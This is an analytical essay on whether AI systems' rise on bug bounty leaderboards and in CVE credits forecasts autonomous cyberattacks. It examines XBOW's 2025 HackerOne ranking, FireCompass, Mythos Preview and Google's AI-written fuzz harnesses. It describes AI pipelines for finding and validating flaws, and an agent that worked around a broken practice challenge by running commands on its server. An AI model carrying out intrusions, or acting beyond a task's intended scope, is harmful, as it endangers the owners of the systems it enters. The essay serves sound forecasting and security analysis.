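# Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits as leading indicators of autonomous offense

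## What the signals count and what they are supposed to foretell

Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits are public records of who found which security flaws in software. In a bug bounty program, an organization offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems. The companies that host these programs publish rankings of the reporters. A vulnerability credit is the line in a public notice that names a flaw's finder. In recent years AI systems have appeared in these records, which used to list only people. Some observers treat their rise as a leading indicator of autonomous offense, meaning a measure that tends to change before the event it is used to predict. In autonomous offense, an AI system finds a way into a target and carries out the intrusion with little or no human direction.

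Attacks that AI carries out on its own are hard to observe directly. They are rare, many victims keep quiet about break-ins or never notice them, and an investigator who finds traces may be unable to tell how much of the work a human did. Flaws found by AI, however, are published with a date and often the finder's name, because finders want credit and users need to install the fix. Observers therefore track these flaws to anticipate attacks. They did so in 2025, when XBOW, an AI system that hunts for flaws, took first place on a leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne. They did so again in the summer of 2026, when the research institute Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organizations had published in June, more than three times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April.

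### From a flaw to an intrusion

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, in essence, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is the code or series of inputs that does this. An intrusion is an unauthorized entry into a system, and it need not involve a vulnerability, since an attacker can also get in with a stolen password.

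Suppose an online shop's search box passes a visitor's text to the database unchecked, so that the database runs part of the text as a command, a flaw known as SQL injection. Someone might find it by reading the code, typing odd things into the box, or fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to provoke crashes that reveal flaws. The finder then has to prove that the flaw works, for example by using a harmless command to make the database return its version number. Builders of AI tools often give this step to a validator, an automatic check that a claimed flaw works, such as a browser that confirms that injected code ran.

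An attacker still has most of the work ahead. The exploit has to work reliably on the shop's real servers, despite any filters protecting them, and yield access, perhaps through an administrator's password. The attacker then has to move from the web server through the network to the machines that hold the payment records and pursue a goal there, such as copying the records or encrypting them for ransom. Autonomous offense means an AI system does all or nearly all of this.

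| Step | Public records that cover it |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Bug bounty reports, CVE entries |
| Prove it | Bug bounty reports that pass checking; CVE entries in part |
| Make a reliable exploit | Lists of exploited vulnerabilities, indirectly |
| Gain access | Lists of exploited vulnerabilities in part, incident reports |
| Move through the network | Incident reports |
| Reach a goal | Incident reports |

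How much work remains after the proof depends on the flaw. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, responds to an objection from someone at a large vendor that sandboxes, hardened memory management and other layered defenses will keep exploits hard to write even once AI agents make flaws easy to find. Jericho grants that this is more or less right for the most demanding memory-corruption flaws. But those defenses don't stop an SQL injection on the open internet that reaches a company's production database. Finding that kind of flaw is most of the work of exploiting it, whereas a flaw in a modern browser can take much more work to exploit after it is found. A total that counts both kinds together hides this difference.

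### How a report becomes a point or an entry

Besides bug bounty programs, organizations run vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), which give people who report flaws recognition but usually no money. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of 264 vendors, cites earlier work for the view that both kinds of program motivate researchers and help vendors improve security.

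A report to either kind goes through triage, which checks whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious. Where the customer pays for this service, the platform's own analysts look first. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, one analyst describes validating each report, removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, and passing the rest to the customer. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes a similar procedure at a second platform, where the triage team tries to reproduce the flaw and checks that it is within the program's scope. The customer may then check again. GitLab, a software company, instructs its security staff in the runbook *HackerOne Process* to trust HackerOne's validation but verify it, close duplicates, compute a severity score, open an internal ticket, and then mark the report as triaged.

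HackerOne's *Report States* says that a resolved report adds 7 points to the reporter's reputation, which is a running total. An "informative" report, which is true but requires no action, adds nothing. A report closed as "not applicable" subtracts 5 points, and spam subtracts 10. A duplicate adds 2 points if the original report ends as resolved and subtracts 5 if it ends as not applicable. HackerOne keeps a separate score called impact, the average weight of a reporter's findings, whereas reputation rewards volume. On these figures alone, a reporter whose submissions all end as either resolved or not applicable gains points as long as more than five in twelve are resolved, and gains them faster by sending more reports, which a machine can do in great numbers.

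Triage should also filter out low-quality AI reports. Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for machine-written reports that identify no real or relevant flaw. Jericho describes a batch in which every vulnerability was hallucinated and the reports referred to files that did not exist in the repository.

Each entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue has a unique number assigned by a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is often the vendor of the affected product. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign the number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to act. A vendor that is not a CNA can request a number from MITRE, a nonprofit that serves as a CNA of last resort.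 If the vendor is unwilling or can't be reached, MITRE accepts a request from the finder.

To assign a number, a CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that the flaw exists and an expectation that it will become public. Nobody has to produce a working exploit. If the CNA still can't clearly decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number anyway, and it may later reject the entry. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the program's podcast, We Speak CVE, covers how a rejected record differs from one tagged "disputed." Under the rules, CNAs should publish flaws that could do significant harm or that require action from others. A small hole that a company repairs in its own website may meet neither condition, so a bounty report about it can earn points on a leaderboard without appearing in the catalogue.

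Crediting whoever found a vulnerability is voluntary. The CVE Program forbids credit in an entry's description but allows it in an optional field or in the vendor's advisory. A CVE is AI-credited if an AI system is named in its record or advisory, or by its finder, as having found the flaw or helped find it. If no one mentions the AI system's role, the CVE looks the same as one for a flaw found by humans.

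Most entries also carry a severity score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and up counts as high and 9.0 and up as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's analysts assume the worst when information is missing, so a flaw gets a 10.0 if the vendor has published no details about it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that anyone, human or machine, could turn the flaw into an attack.

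### Four tests for a leading indicator

An indicator of autonomous offense has to pass the same four tests that a falling barometer passes as a sign of a storm. It has to change before the offense arrives, change because of the same thing that brings the offense, hold fairly steady when no offense is coming, and have readings that mean the same thing next year as they do today.

Counts of published flaws can lag behind discovery. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) plots CVE entries by publication date, but a finder may have kept a flaw private for months while the vendor wrote a fix. Mythos Preview was already finding bugs before Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, which Epoch AI thinks may have raised the previous month's counts. Attacks can also come before publication. Attackers exploit a zero-day before its vendor has a fix, and an n-day after its disclosure. The American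 cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck both list known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23.43 percent of KEVs showed such evidence on or before the day of publication. That figure describes individual flaws, so a count of AI finds could still rise a year before AI attacks do, even if some of the flaws in it were published too late to warn of their own exploitation.

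More skilled AI systems could increase both vulnerability discoveries and attacks. But discoveries also increase when a laboratory gives defenders access to a model. Anthropic gave trusted partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could harden their software, and OpenAI began a similar program on May 7, 2026. Such programs produce a burst of published flaws. If vendors fix them and users install the fixes, attackers have fewer flaws to exploit, so the signal rises even though the danger has fallen, at least for that software.

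Vulnerability counts have also jumped for reasons other than AI. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, recalled a jump in August 2008 in reports of an obscure kind of flaw involving symlinks (files that point to other files). A single researcher with a rudimentary but effective method had caused it. Both men maintained vulnerability databases at the time, and Martin is the Jericho of the 2026 essay. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to monthly CVE counts since 2017 and dated the acceleration in growth to October 2022, too early for AI to explain it.

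Drift in meaning may be the hardest of the four to notice, because the name of the series stays the same. Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and then, as Epoch AI notes, began to assign CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had carried over to older versions. This raised the count even though the kernel had not suddenly become worse. Until April 2026, NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, scored every submitted CVE itself, even when the CNA had already scored it. The CNA rules in force since August 25, 2026 contain new guidance on when an insecure default setting counts as a vulnerability, so a CNA that follows them closely may publish entries it would not have published in July.

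### Taking the count apart

One can write the number of published AI finds as a product:

published AI finds = flaws present × share searched × chance of detection × chance of being reported × chance of acceptance × chance of being credited to AI

Each probability in the formula applies only to what remains after the previous step. The formula condenses a sequence that Christey and Martin described in 2013, which starts with a researcher picking a piece of software and ends with a database maintainer deciding whether to add an entry. It also adds a final term for AI.

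Only the chance of detection, the probability that an AI system notices a flaw that exists in the software it examines, measures the system's capability. Even this probability is an average over easy and hard flaws, so it can rise without any improvement in the system if its operators switch from well-tested code to neglected code.

The number of flaws present grows with the amount of software in the world. The share searched depends on money, access and taste: Snyk's *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* puts the choice of something worth looking into at the very start of the research process, before any skill at finding flaws comes into play. A cheaper model raises this share even if it is no sharper than its predecessor. (Cheapness helps attackers too, so a forecaster should keep track of it, but separately.)

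Whoever finds a bug decides whether to report it. Christey and Martin knew of a prominent researcher in industrial control systems who stopped publishing his finds because secrecy gave his new business an advantage. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had identified more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity, but Epoch AI points out that not all of them had become public. Attackers, whom the indicator is supposed to warn about, will almost never report a flaw, because they would lose the use of it. The count can measure defenders' skill, but inferring attackers' skill from it requires assuming that they have, or will soon have, similar tools.

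Triage staff and CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide which reports to accept, removing duplicates and any invalid reports they catch. Whoever fills in the optional credit field decides who is credited, and a company that sells AI security tools has a strong incentive to make sure someone fills it in.

The formula assumes one entry per flaw. Christey and Martin warned that one database may assign a single identifier to ten vulnerabilities while another assigns one to each, a difference they called abstraction bias. A forecaster who compares two sources has to account for this difference before applying the formula.

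A hypothetical example shows how much the count can change without any change in the AI systems' skill. Suppose some software contains 10,000 flaws and the systems' skill stays the same from one year to the next.

| Term | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share searched | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of being reported | 50% | 50% |
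| Chance of acceptance | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of being credited to AI | 50% | 75% |
| Published AI finds | 40 | 120 |

In a hypothetical first year, AI systems search software that contains 1,000 flaws and detect 200. Their operators report 100 of these, triage staff and CNAs accept 80, and 40 are published with an AI credit. In the second year, customers pay for twice as much searching, and finders name their AI tools in three-quarters of accepted reports, up from half. If the other rates stay the same, the number of AI credits triples to 120, even though the systems are no better at finding flaws.

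The count can also fail to show a real improvement. Suppose that in a third year the chance of detection doubles to 40 percent, but finders report only a quarter of what they find because they are waiting for overworked vendors to write fixes. If everything else is the same as in year two, the count is again 120, even though the systems have become twice as good.

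## XBOW's ranking on HackerOne in 2025

On June 24, 2025, the startup XBOW announced that its AI system, also called XBOW, held first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. No AI system had led that board before. The company had first tried the system on practice puzzles and open-source programs, then wanted to test it on live websites without access to their code. On HackerOne, the owners of those websites decide whether a report is valid, and their verdicts are better evidence than the developer's own benchmark. But the ranking combines many verdicts, so its meaning depends on how HackerOne adds them up.

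### How HackerOne adds up points

A new account starts with 100 points of reputation. Bounties add to the points for report outcomes, and HackerOne's *Reputation* gives the full scale.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Report triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a report that the program later resolves | +2 |
| Duplicate filed after the program resolved the original | 0 |
| Informative report, or one that the reporter withdraws | 0 |
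| Report not applicable, or duplicate of such a report | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that is already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty at least one standard deviation above the program's mean | +50 |
| Bounty above the mean by less than that | +25 |
| Bounty at the mean, or below it by up to one standard deviation | +15 |
| Bounty lower than that | +10 |

HackerOne awards the 7 points at triage, before anyone has fixed the flaw, and takes them back if the program closes the report as anything other than resolved.

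The points a bounty earns depend on how it compares with what the program usually pays. In a program whose bounties average $1,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of $600, a $1,600 bounty earns 50 points, a $1,200 bounty 25, a $700 bounty 15 and a $300 bounty 10. If the program paid five times as much for every flaw, each would earn the same points as before. Severity therefore affects the ranking indirectly, through how much a program pays for one flaw compared with its others.

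HackerOne publishes two averages next to the running total. Its *Signal & Impact* defines signal as the average points per report outcome, from −10 to 7, and impact as the average points per bounty, from 0 to 50. Signal excludes duplicate, informative and withdrawn reports, so someone who files 100 valid reports and 1,000 informative ones keeps a perfect 7.

The main leaderboard ranks people by reputation alone. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists eight others, including one that counts only points from high and critical flaws, one for newcomers, and an opt-in one for each country. Viewers can restrict most of the boards to paid programs or to VDPs. FireCompass (2026), a security company that later competed on the boards, notes that they reset each quarter. A reporter with a backlog of untriaged reports can therefore earn points from them in the new quarter. XBOW noted that it had no such backlog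 in the spring of 2025.

In a hypothetical quarter, one reporter files 200 reports. VDPs resolve 100 of them without payment, paid programs resolve 50 with bounties slightly below their averages, and the other 50 are closed as informative. A second reporter, a specialist, files 20 reports, all of which are resolved, each with a bounty in the top class.

| | High-volume reporter | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
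| Points from VDPs | 100 × 7 = 700 | 0 |
| Points from paid programs | 50 × (7 + 15) = 1,100 | 20 × (7 + 50) = 1,140 |
| Total reputation gained | 1,800 | 1,140 |
| Signal | 7 | 7 |
| Impact | 15 | 50 |

On the board for all programs the high-volume reporter wins easily. On the board for paid programs the specialist is narrowly ahead. (The example assumes that VDPs give the same 7 points. HackerOne states the amounts for paid and challenge programs, and says that one class, the Essential VDP, gives none.)

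Other scoring rules would reorder the two again. According to HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard*, the platform decides who gets invitations to private programs by multiplying reputation by the reporter's percentile ranks for signal and impact, which helps the specialist. Since July 2026, Microsoft has based its annual ranking of researchers on the bounty money they earn (Microsoft, 2026). Under a rule like that, the 100 unpaid reports would not count.

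### From a list of websites to a report

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup has the resources to test. Much of the work described in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* was choosing which ones to test.

XBOW first had to determine what it was allowed to attack. Programs publish their scope and rules as web pages, often in a form that software can't parse, so the company had language models read them and staff correct the results by hand. The models and staff still missed things, and one program that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

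Software then expanded the permitted domains into subdomains and scored each site by how promising a target it was. The score was based on login forms, the number of endpoints that accept requests, the underlying technologies, and whether the site had a web application firewall. Large programs often run many copies of one site for testing, and a flaw in one copy probably exists in the rest. To avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly, XBOW compared the text of pages with SimHash, a technique that gives similar texts similar fingerprints. It also compared screenshots taken by an automated browser.

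After this sorting, the agents started work. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that a person gives the system a web address and perhaps login credentials, and it then works alone until it reports exploits. Each task has a time budget. If one takes more than 100 attempts, engineers adjust the system.

A validator then checked each claimed flaw. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, the validator was the browser check described earlier. For some other flaws, it was itself a language model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, preferred fixed checks wherever possible. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he warns against trusting a language model that claims to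 have found a vulnerability. De Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the kind of flaw.

XBOW's security staff read every report before it was submitted, because HackerOne requires human review of findings from automated tools. The company described the system as needing "no human input", which is fair only for the steps from receiving a web address to validating an exploit.

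The importance of the final review is harder to judge. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored by frontpage, one commenter asked how many candidates the staff had to examine to produce a thousand submissions, and how many of them were real. XBOW's account includes neither number. An attacker could skip the review and lose little if it removed only one finding in fifty, but if it removed half, the accepted reports were the joint work of people and machines. De Moor's false-positive rate suggests that the share removed was nearer one in fifty, though the rate is his own estimate and he did not explain how the company measured it.

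### What the programs made of the reports

HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed the US ranking in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, writing that XBOW had climbed to the top of the US board "measured by reputation". The claim that XBOW led the global board came later and has weaker support. It is the company's own account, reported in August by XBOW's head of security, Nico Waisman. His *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) says the system finished the second quarter first on the global board. Press coverage had already blurred the two rankings in June, when Jacobs's *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* opened by placing XBOW at the top of HackerOne's leaderboard without naming a country.

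XBOW said in June that it had submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities, and it gave these outcomes.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New | 33 |
| Awaiting review by the program | 125 |

The rows add up to 1,044, which leaves about 16 reports unexplained. Programs had reached a decision on 886 reports, of which they had accepted 433 (49 percent) and fixed 130 (15 percent). Counting every duplicate as a real flaw that somebody else reported first raises the total to 641 of 886, or 72 percent, but that is too generous, since some of the original reports may have been invalid. None of these figures fits XBOW's statement in the same post that program owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem.

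Some rejections had little to do with whether the flaw existed. XBOW explained that many of the reports closed as "informative" concerned flaws in other companies' products or classes of flaw that a program excludes. Acceptance rates also varied between programs. A commenter in the Hacker News thread found that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of 24 closed reports, while AT&T had accepted 3 of 43. Another pointed out that Disney pays no bounties and AT&T pays up to $5,000, which would draw more competitors to AT&T and leave fewer easy flaws there. Dolan-Gavitt attributed the difference to duplicates and differences in policy. Whatever the reason, XBOW's overall acceptance rate depended heavily on which programs its operators chose.

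The points table roughly shows where XBOW's reputation came from. At 7 points each, its 433 accepted reports are worth 3,031 points before bounties. Triaged reports account for 2,121 of those points, and XBOW says that most of these reports came from VDPs that acknowledged the issue but did not resolve it. If those programs gave points at the usual rate, 70 percent of the points before bounties came from flaws that nobody had yet fixed, mostly in programs that pay nothing. Duplicates could have added at most 416 points or subtracted as many as 1,040. XBOW did not say how many bounties it received, so the points from bounties can't be calculated.

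The company also published the severity that program owners had assigned to its submissions over the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Two-thirds were medium or low, and 6 percent were critical. The total of 885 almost exactly matches the number of decided reports, probably by coincidence. The outcomes cover everything submitted up to June, while the ratings cover only 90 days, and a program can rate a report that it later closes as a duplicate. Multiplying 54 by 49 percent therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many critical flaws the programs accepted.

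### Volume and depth

Prins accepted that XBOW had found many bugs, but complained that systems like it "excel in volume" and not yet in business impact. According to CyberScoop, he compared XBOW to people who make a living from many small bugs and put its reputation score at around 17, which reflected a focus on lower- to medium-severity issues.

The figure of 17 fits XBOW's impact score, which runs to 50, and CyberScoop mentions a scale of 1 to 50 in the same article. It can't be signal, which stops at 7, or reputation, because an account starts at 100 and one with hundreds of accepted reports should have thousands of points. A reporter gets an impact of 17 from four bounties slightly below a program's average for every one moderately above it. That agrees with Prins's description, within limits. Impact covers only reports to paid programs, so it leaves out the VDPs from which XBOW drew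 so many points. It also measures a bounty against what the program usually pays, so a serious flaw can earn an average bounty at a company where serious flaws are common.

Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, explained the pattern to CyberScoop by saying that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's badges on HackerOne and saw data leaks, cross-site scripting and command injection, which she called "surface material". XBOW's method also favors flaws that a program can easily confirm, because a validator needs an unambiguous sign of success. Code running in a browser is such a sign, but a validator can't identify a double refund as a flaw unless it has information that the shop meant to pay only once.

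De Moor disputed the characterization and promised examples of more complex bugs. The most prominent find in the June announcement was a flaw affecting more than 2,000 hosts in the login portal of GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product for remote access to company networks. Dolan-Gavitt identified it on Hacker News as cross-site scripting. The flaw was of a familiar kind but in an important place, so it partly supports both sides. Dolan-Gavitt had a better example of ingenuity from the practice challenges. An agent trying to exploit a known flaw in Jenkins, a program for building software, worked out that the challenge was broken. It then used the flaw to run commands on the server, diagnosed the fault and found a way around it.

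Forecasters of attacks should take less comfort than the critics suggested from the flaws being "easy to confirm." In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins includes remote code execution among the flaws that AI agents find consistently. It lets an outsider run commands on someone else's server and is often the most serious flaw a website can have. Clear feedback helps an attacker's agent just as it helps a bounty hunter's. The leaderboard leaves out many flaws that matter to businesses, but the ones it captures include some of the most useful for breaking in.

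The objection about human direction is also somewhat weaker here. Ellis called XBOW's workflow "autonomous within the scope you set for it", and de Moor agreed that someone has to decide where to point the system. But criminals can choose their own victims, and an AI system that breaks into whatever address it is given would still carry out the intrusion with little human direction.

A stronger objection in 2025 was that XBOW had earned less in bounties than it cost to run. De Moor admitted this, though he expected computing to get cheaper. Unlike an ordinary bounty hunter, a company with investors can absorb such losses for the publicity and test results. The 2025 ranking therefore showed that AI could do the work, but not whether anyone would pay for it without a product to advertise.

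Everyone in this argument had a commercial interest in it. Prins and Ellis founded companies that sell access to human hackers, and XBOW ended its announcement by offering a product demonstration.

### Companies get their own board

Multiple people complained to CyberScoop that it made little sense to rank a company's tool against individuals. Prins agreed, because XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. He said its use of AI was not unusual, since many hackers used it too. On August 5, 2025, HackerOne announced that its leaderboard would distinguish individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives".

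The rules HackerOne introduced afterward separate accounts by whether they belong to a company, not by whether they use AI. HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* describes a label for accounts that do research as a legal entity. The leaderboard shows individuals by default, and visitors must change a filter to see businesses. AI agents have no separate registration path. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 11, 2026, require companies to identify themselves, but exempt individuals who work together or who set up a company just to collect their rewards. One person using a capable agent is therefore still listed as an individual, and the business label doesn't indicate how much of the work was automated.

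The terms also require commercial members to get permission before using HackerOne's name in press releases or using data from the platform to train AI models. Both uses had made the race attractive. XBOW said in June 2025 that the competition helped it collect records of its agents' work to improve its own models.

By then XBOW had stopped competing. On August 18, 2025, less than two weeks after the boards split, Waisman wrote that the company considered it settled that an autonomous system could match human hackers. It would concentrate on testing customers' software before release and use HackerOne to try out experimental abilities. The system kept finding flaws, and XBOW later received credit for a CVE in a Microsoft product. The sharp fall in its rank that autumn reflected the company's decision to stop competing, not a loss of skill.

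### AI systems on the boards in 2026

Other companies also competed for HackerOne rankings. The January 2026 press release *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) came from HACKBOX, despite its title. It announced that the company's AI product had come first in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings" for the fourth quarter of 2025. The release doesn't give the number of accepted reports, and it is unclear which leaderboard it refers to, because monthly and quarterly rankings differ.

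FireCompass published much more about the AI agent it ran on HackerOne from April to July 2026. It reported placing third for the second quarter on the US leaderboard for businesses, filtered to web applications. Of the 150 reports the agent filed that quarter, programs triaged 13 and resolved 6. Another 58 were duplicates, 49 were informative, 6 were not applicable, and 18 were still under review. The 19 triaged or resolved reports were enough for third place, whereas XBOW had needed hundreds to lead the mixed leaderboard a year earlier. Programs accepted 14 percent of the reports they had decided on, less than a third of XBOW's share.

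FireCompass argues that its agent was capable but slow. It counts the duplicates as real flaws, for a total of 77 of 150, and says findings waited in a queue because it paid for one shift of human reviewers a day instead of three. The delay surely lost it some credit, but nobody outside the company can say how much without the filing times. Duplicates also tend to be flaws that several hunters found easily. The order of filing would hardly matter to an attacker, since a flaw stays usable until someone fixes it, so in this respect the rank understates what the agent could do.

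FireCompass' publicity shows how much choice companies have in which leaderboard rankings they advertise. *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) poses a question about "the world's top 3" on the basis of third place on a filtered American leaderboard for companies, and states that HackerOne had not verified the release. FireCompass' *XBEN Benchmark Report* cites second place for the same quarter and sixth place of all time. The company also advertised that it had placed ahead of XBOW in points from serious flaws, using a snapshot from July 17, seventeen days into a new quarter and eleven months after XBOW had stopped trying to climb the rankings.

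The $5,000 monthly budget may not cover human oversight. The press release includes oversight in that figure, but the company's longer account describes the sum as spending on cloud services and AI. If the reviewers' wages were extra, each accepted report cost considerably more than the advertised figure implies.

In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) report that their agent found 126 bugs in five months. They write that since December 2025, any skilled hacker has been able to spend hundreds of dollars on an AI model and find thousands of dollars' worth of bounties. According to a summary by PentesterLab (2026), a training company, programs had accepted 77 of the reports or still had them in triage, 35 were duplicates, and 14 were informative or not applicable. The two hunters rated 88 of the bugs (70 percent) high or critical, compared with a third of XBOW's submissions in 2025.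 These figures are self-reported, and the two chose their targets well and knew what to look for. But if the economics they describe are roughly right, XBOW's losses belonged to a brief period. Leaderboards for companies would not show the hunters' results, because they would count as individuals.

The range of flaws had widened too, though less than the severity figures suggest. Nearly a third of FireCompass's 150 reports concerned broken access control. An agent might find such a flaw by changing an account number in a request and receiving another customer's data, which takes some understanding of who should see what. Only five or six reports concerned business logic, the category in which Prins had found AI weakest. His chief executive, Kara Sprague, still held that view in late 2026. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026),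 her examples are abusing a refund process and bypassing an approval. She cites a survey in which 72 percent of researchers named business logic as their fastest-growing category, but concedes that this shows where people are finding opportunities and doesn't prove how long their advantage will last. She also expects routine medium-severity bugs to earn less. Companies may then stop pursuing such bugs on the leaderboards, even as their agents get better at finding them.

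### What a high rank can support

XBOW's first place is good evidence that, by the middle of 2025, an AI system with human help at the start and end of the process could find and prove hundreds of real flaws in live websites that had not been set up as tests. The websites' owners had no reason to overstate its results. Doubts about severity, duplicates and publicity reduce the number of flaws that count, but not to near zero.

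XBOW's rank alone doesn't show how it compares with the best human hackers. One commenter on Hacker News, who admired XBOW's engineers, observed that most HackerOne programs pay too little to attract the top people in the field, who work on harder problems elsewhere. First place means earning more points for accepted work than anyone else who entered that quarter. A first-place rank also can't rise any further. If every competitor adopts an equally good agent, all of them improve but the average rank stays the same, so the leaderboard is least informative when AI use is most widespread.

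The number of accepted reports per site tested and the cost per accepted report would be better measures of skill. XBOW published neither the number of sites its agents examined nor the amount it spent, so readers can't tell whether an agent is better at detecting flaws or its owner paid for more searching.

The largest gap in these rankings as a measure of offensive ability is what an attacker does after proving that a vulnerability exists. HackerOne awards no points for moving through a network or reaching a goal there. Bikash Barai, FireCompass's chief executive, concluded from his company's ranking that attackers with a very small investment "can be as powerful as the world's top hackers". His experiment could not have tested that, because FireCompass, as a responsible participant should, blocked its agent from writing, changing or deleting data by default, limited its request rate and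 kept it within each program's permitted scope.

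## AI searches of open-source code

A leaderboard rank depends on which websites a company chose to test and on who else was competing that quarter. The results of searching well-known open-source programs depend less on either. OpenSSL provides encryption for much of the internet, SQLite is a widely used database engine, and curl transfers data in more than twenty billion installations. Their source code is public, so anyone can repeat a search. Years of fuzzing and audits have already removed many of the flaws that older methods find easily, so an AI system that finds another flaw has found something those methods missed. The maintainers then judge the report, and because they have to fix whatever they accept, they have little reason to exaggerate the tool's success.

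Attackers can download open-source code and search it without a login, a rate limit or anyone's permission. In this respect, searching curl's source resembles an attacker's preparation more closely than testing a live website for a bounty does.

### Harnesses written by a language model

OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016, continuously fuzzes open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. An AI search of one of these projects therefore starts after fuzzing has already helped remove bugs.

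A fuzzer can't test a software library directly, because a library's functions run only when another program calls them. Someone has to write a harness (Google calls it a fuzz target), a small program that converts the fuzzer's bytes into input a function accepts and calls the function with it. For a library that reads a data format, the harness might pass the bytes as if they were a file. OSS-Fuzz builds the harness with sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it touches memory it shouldn't.

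According to Google, a system called ClusterFuzz then runs the harness and, when it finds a bug, automatically files a report and copies in the project's owners. After the developers fix the bug, ClusterFuzz checks the fix. The report becomes public at that point or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. Because ClusterFuzz finds bugs by running the harness, each one comes with an input that makes the program fail, so nobody has to rely on a language model's claim that the bug exists.

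Fuzzing's weakness is that it only tests code that some harness reaches. Google tracks this with line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during fuzzing. In 2023 it began asking a language model to write more harnesses, while an ordinary fuzzer still searched for the bugs. At first the harnesses wouldn't compile, but after several rounds of revising the prompts, Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) reported coverage gains of between 1.5 and 31 percent. In one sample project, tinyxml2, coverage rose from 38 to 69 percent. Google estimated that matching this by hand would take at least a day, and that doing the same for every OSS-Fuzz project would take years.

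Google divided a developer's work on a harness into five steps: draft it, make it compile, run it and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and find the cause of any crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. The model handled the first two in 2023 and the first four by November 2024. Google had also started giving it more information about each project, such as type definitions and existing tests, to reduce hallucinations.

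Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported better coverage in 272 projects, more than 370,000 newly covered lines of code, and 26 new vulnerabilities. The best known, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. The flaw had probably existed for two decades, and Google thought the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

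The age of the OpenSSL flaw, which impressed people, is weak evidence of the model's skill. If no harness could reach the faulty code, the flaw survived for twenty years mainly because nobody had tested that code. Google's largest gain in coverage is weak evidence for the same reason, since the project's existing harnesses had reached only 77 lines, compared with 5,434 for the new ones. The OpenSSL flaw was also fairly mild. The Hacker News (2024), a security news site, gives its CVSS score as 4.3, in the medium range, although the flaw could in principle let an attacker run code as well as crash the program.

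A flaw in cJSON, a small library for reading data, is better evidence because a model-written harness exposed it even though a human-written harness already fuzzed the function that contained it. According to Google, running a line of code once doesn't test it under every combination of settings and prior events, so a second harness that calls the same function differently can reveal new flaws.

In all 26 cases the model was code-bison, an early Google model for writing code, according to SC Media. Exposing a flaw had not required understanding it, so in 2024 the 26 finds were not evidence that AI could break into computers. They also made up only about a quarter of one percent of the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had by then reported in eight years.

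The list that Google keeps with the harness-writing software later grew to 30 flaws. Sorted by type, they look like this.

| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reading outside the memory set aside for some data | 19 |
| Writing outside it, or both reading and writing | 4 |
| Using memory after the program has released it | 2 |
| Using memory before the program has filled it | 2 |
| Stack buffer underflow (access just before the start of a buffer) | 1 |
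| Remote code execution in a Java project | 1 |
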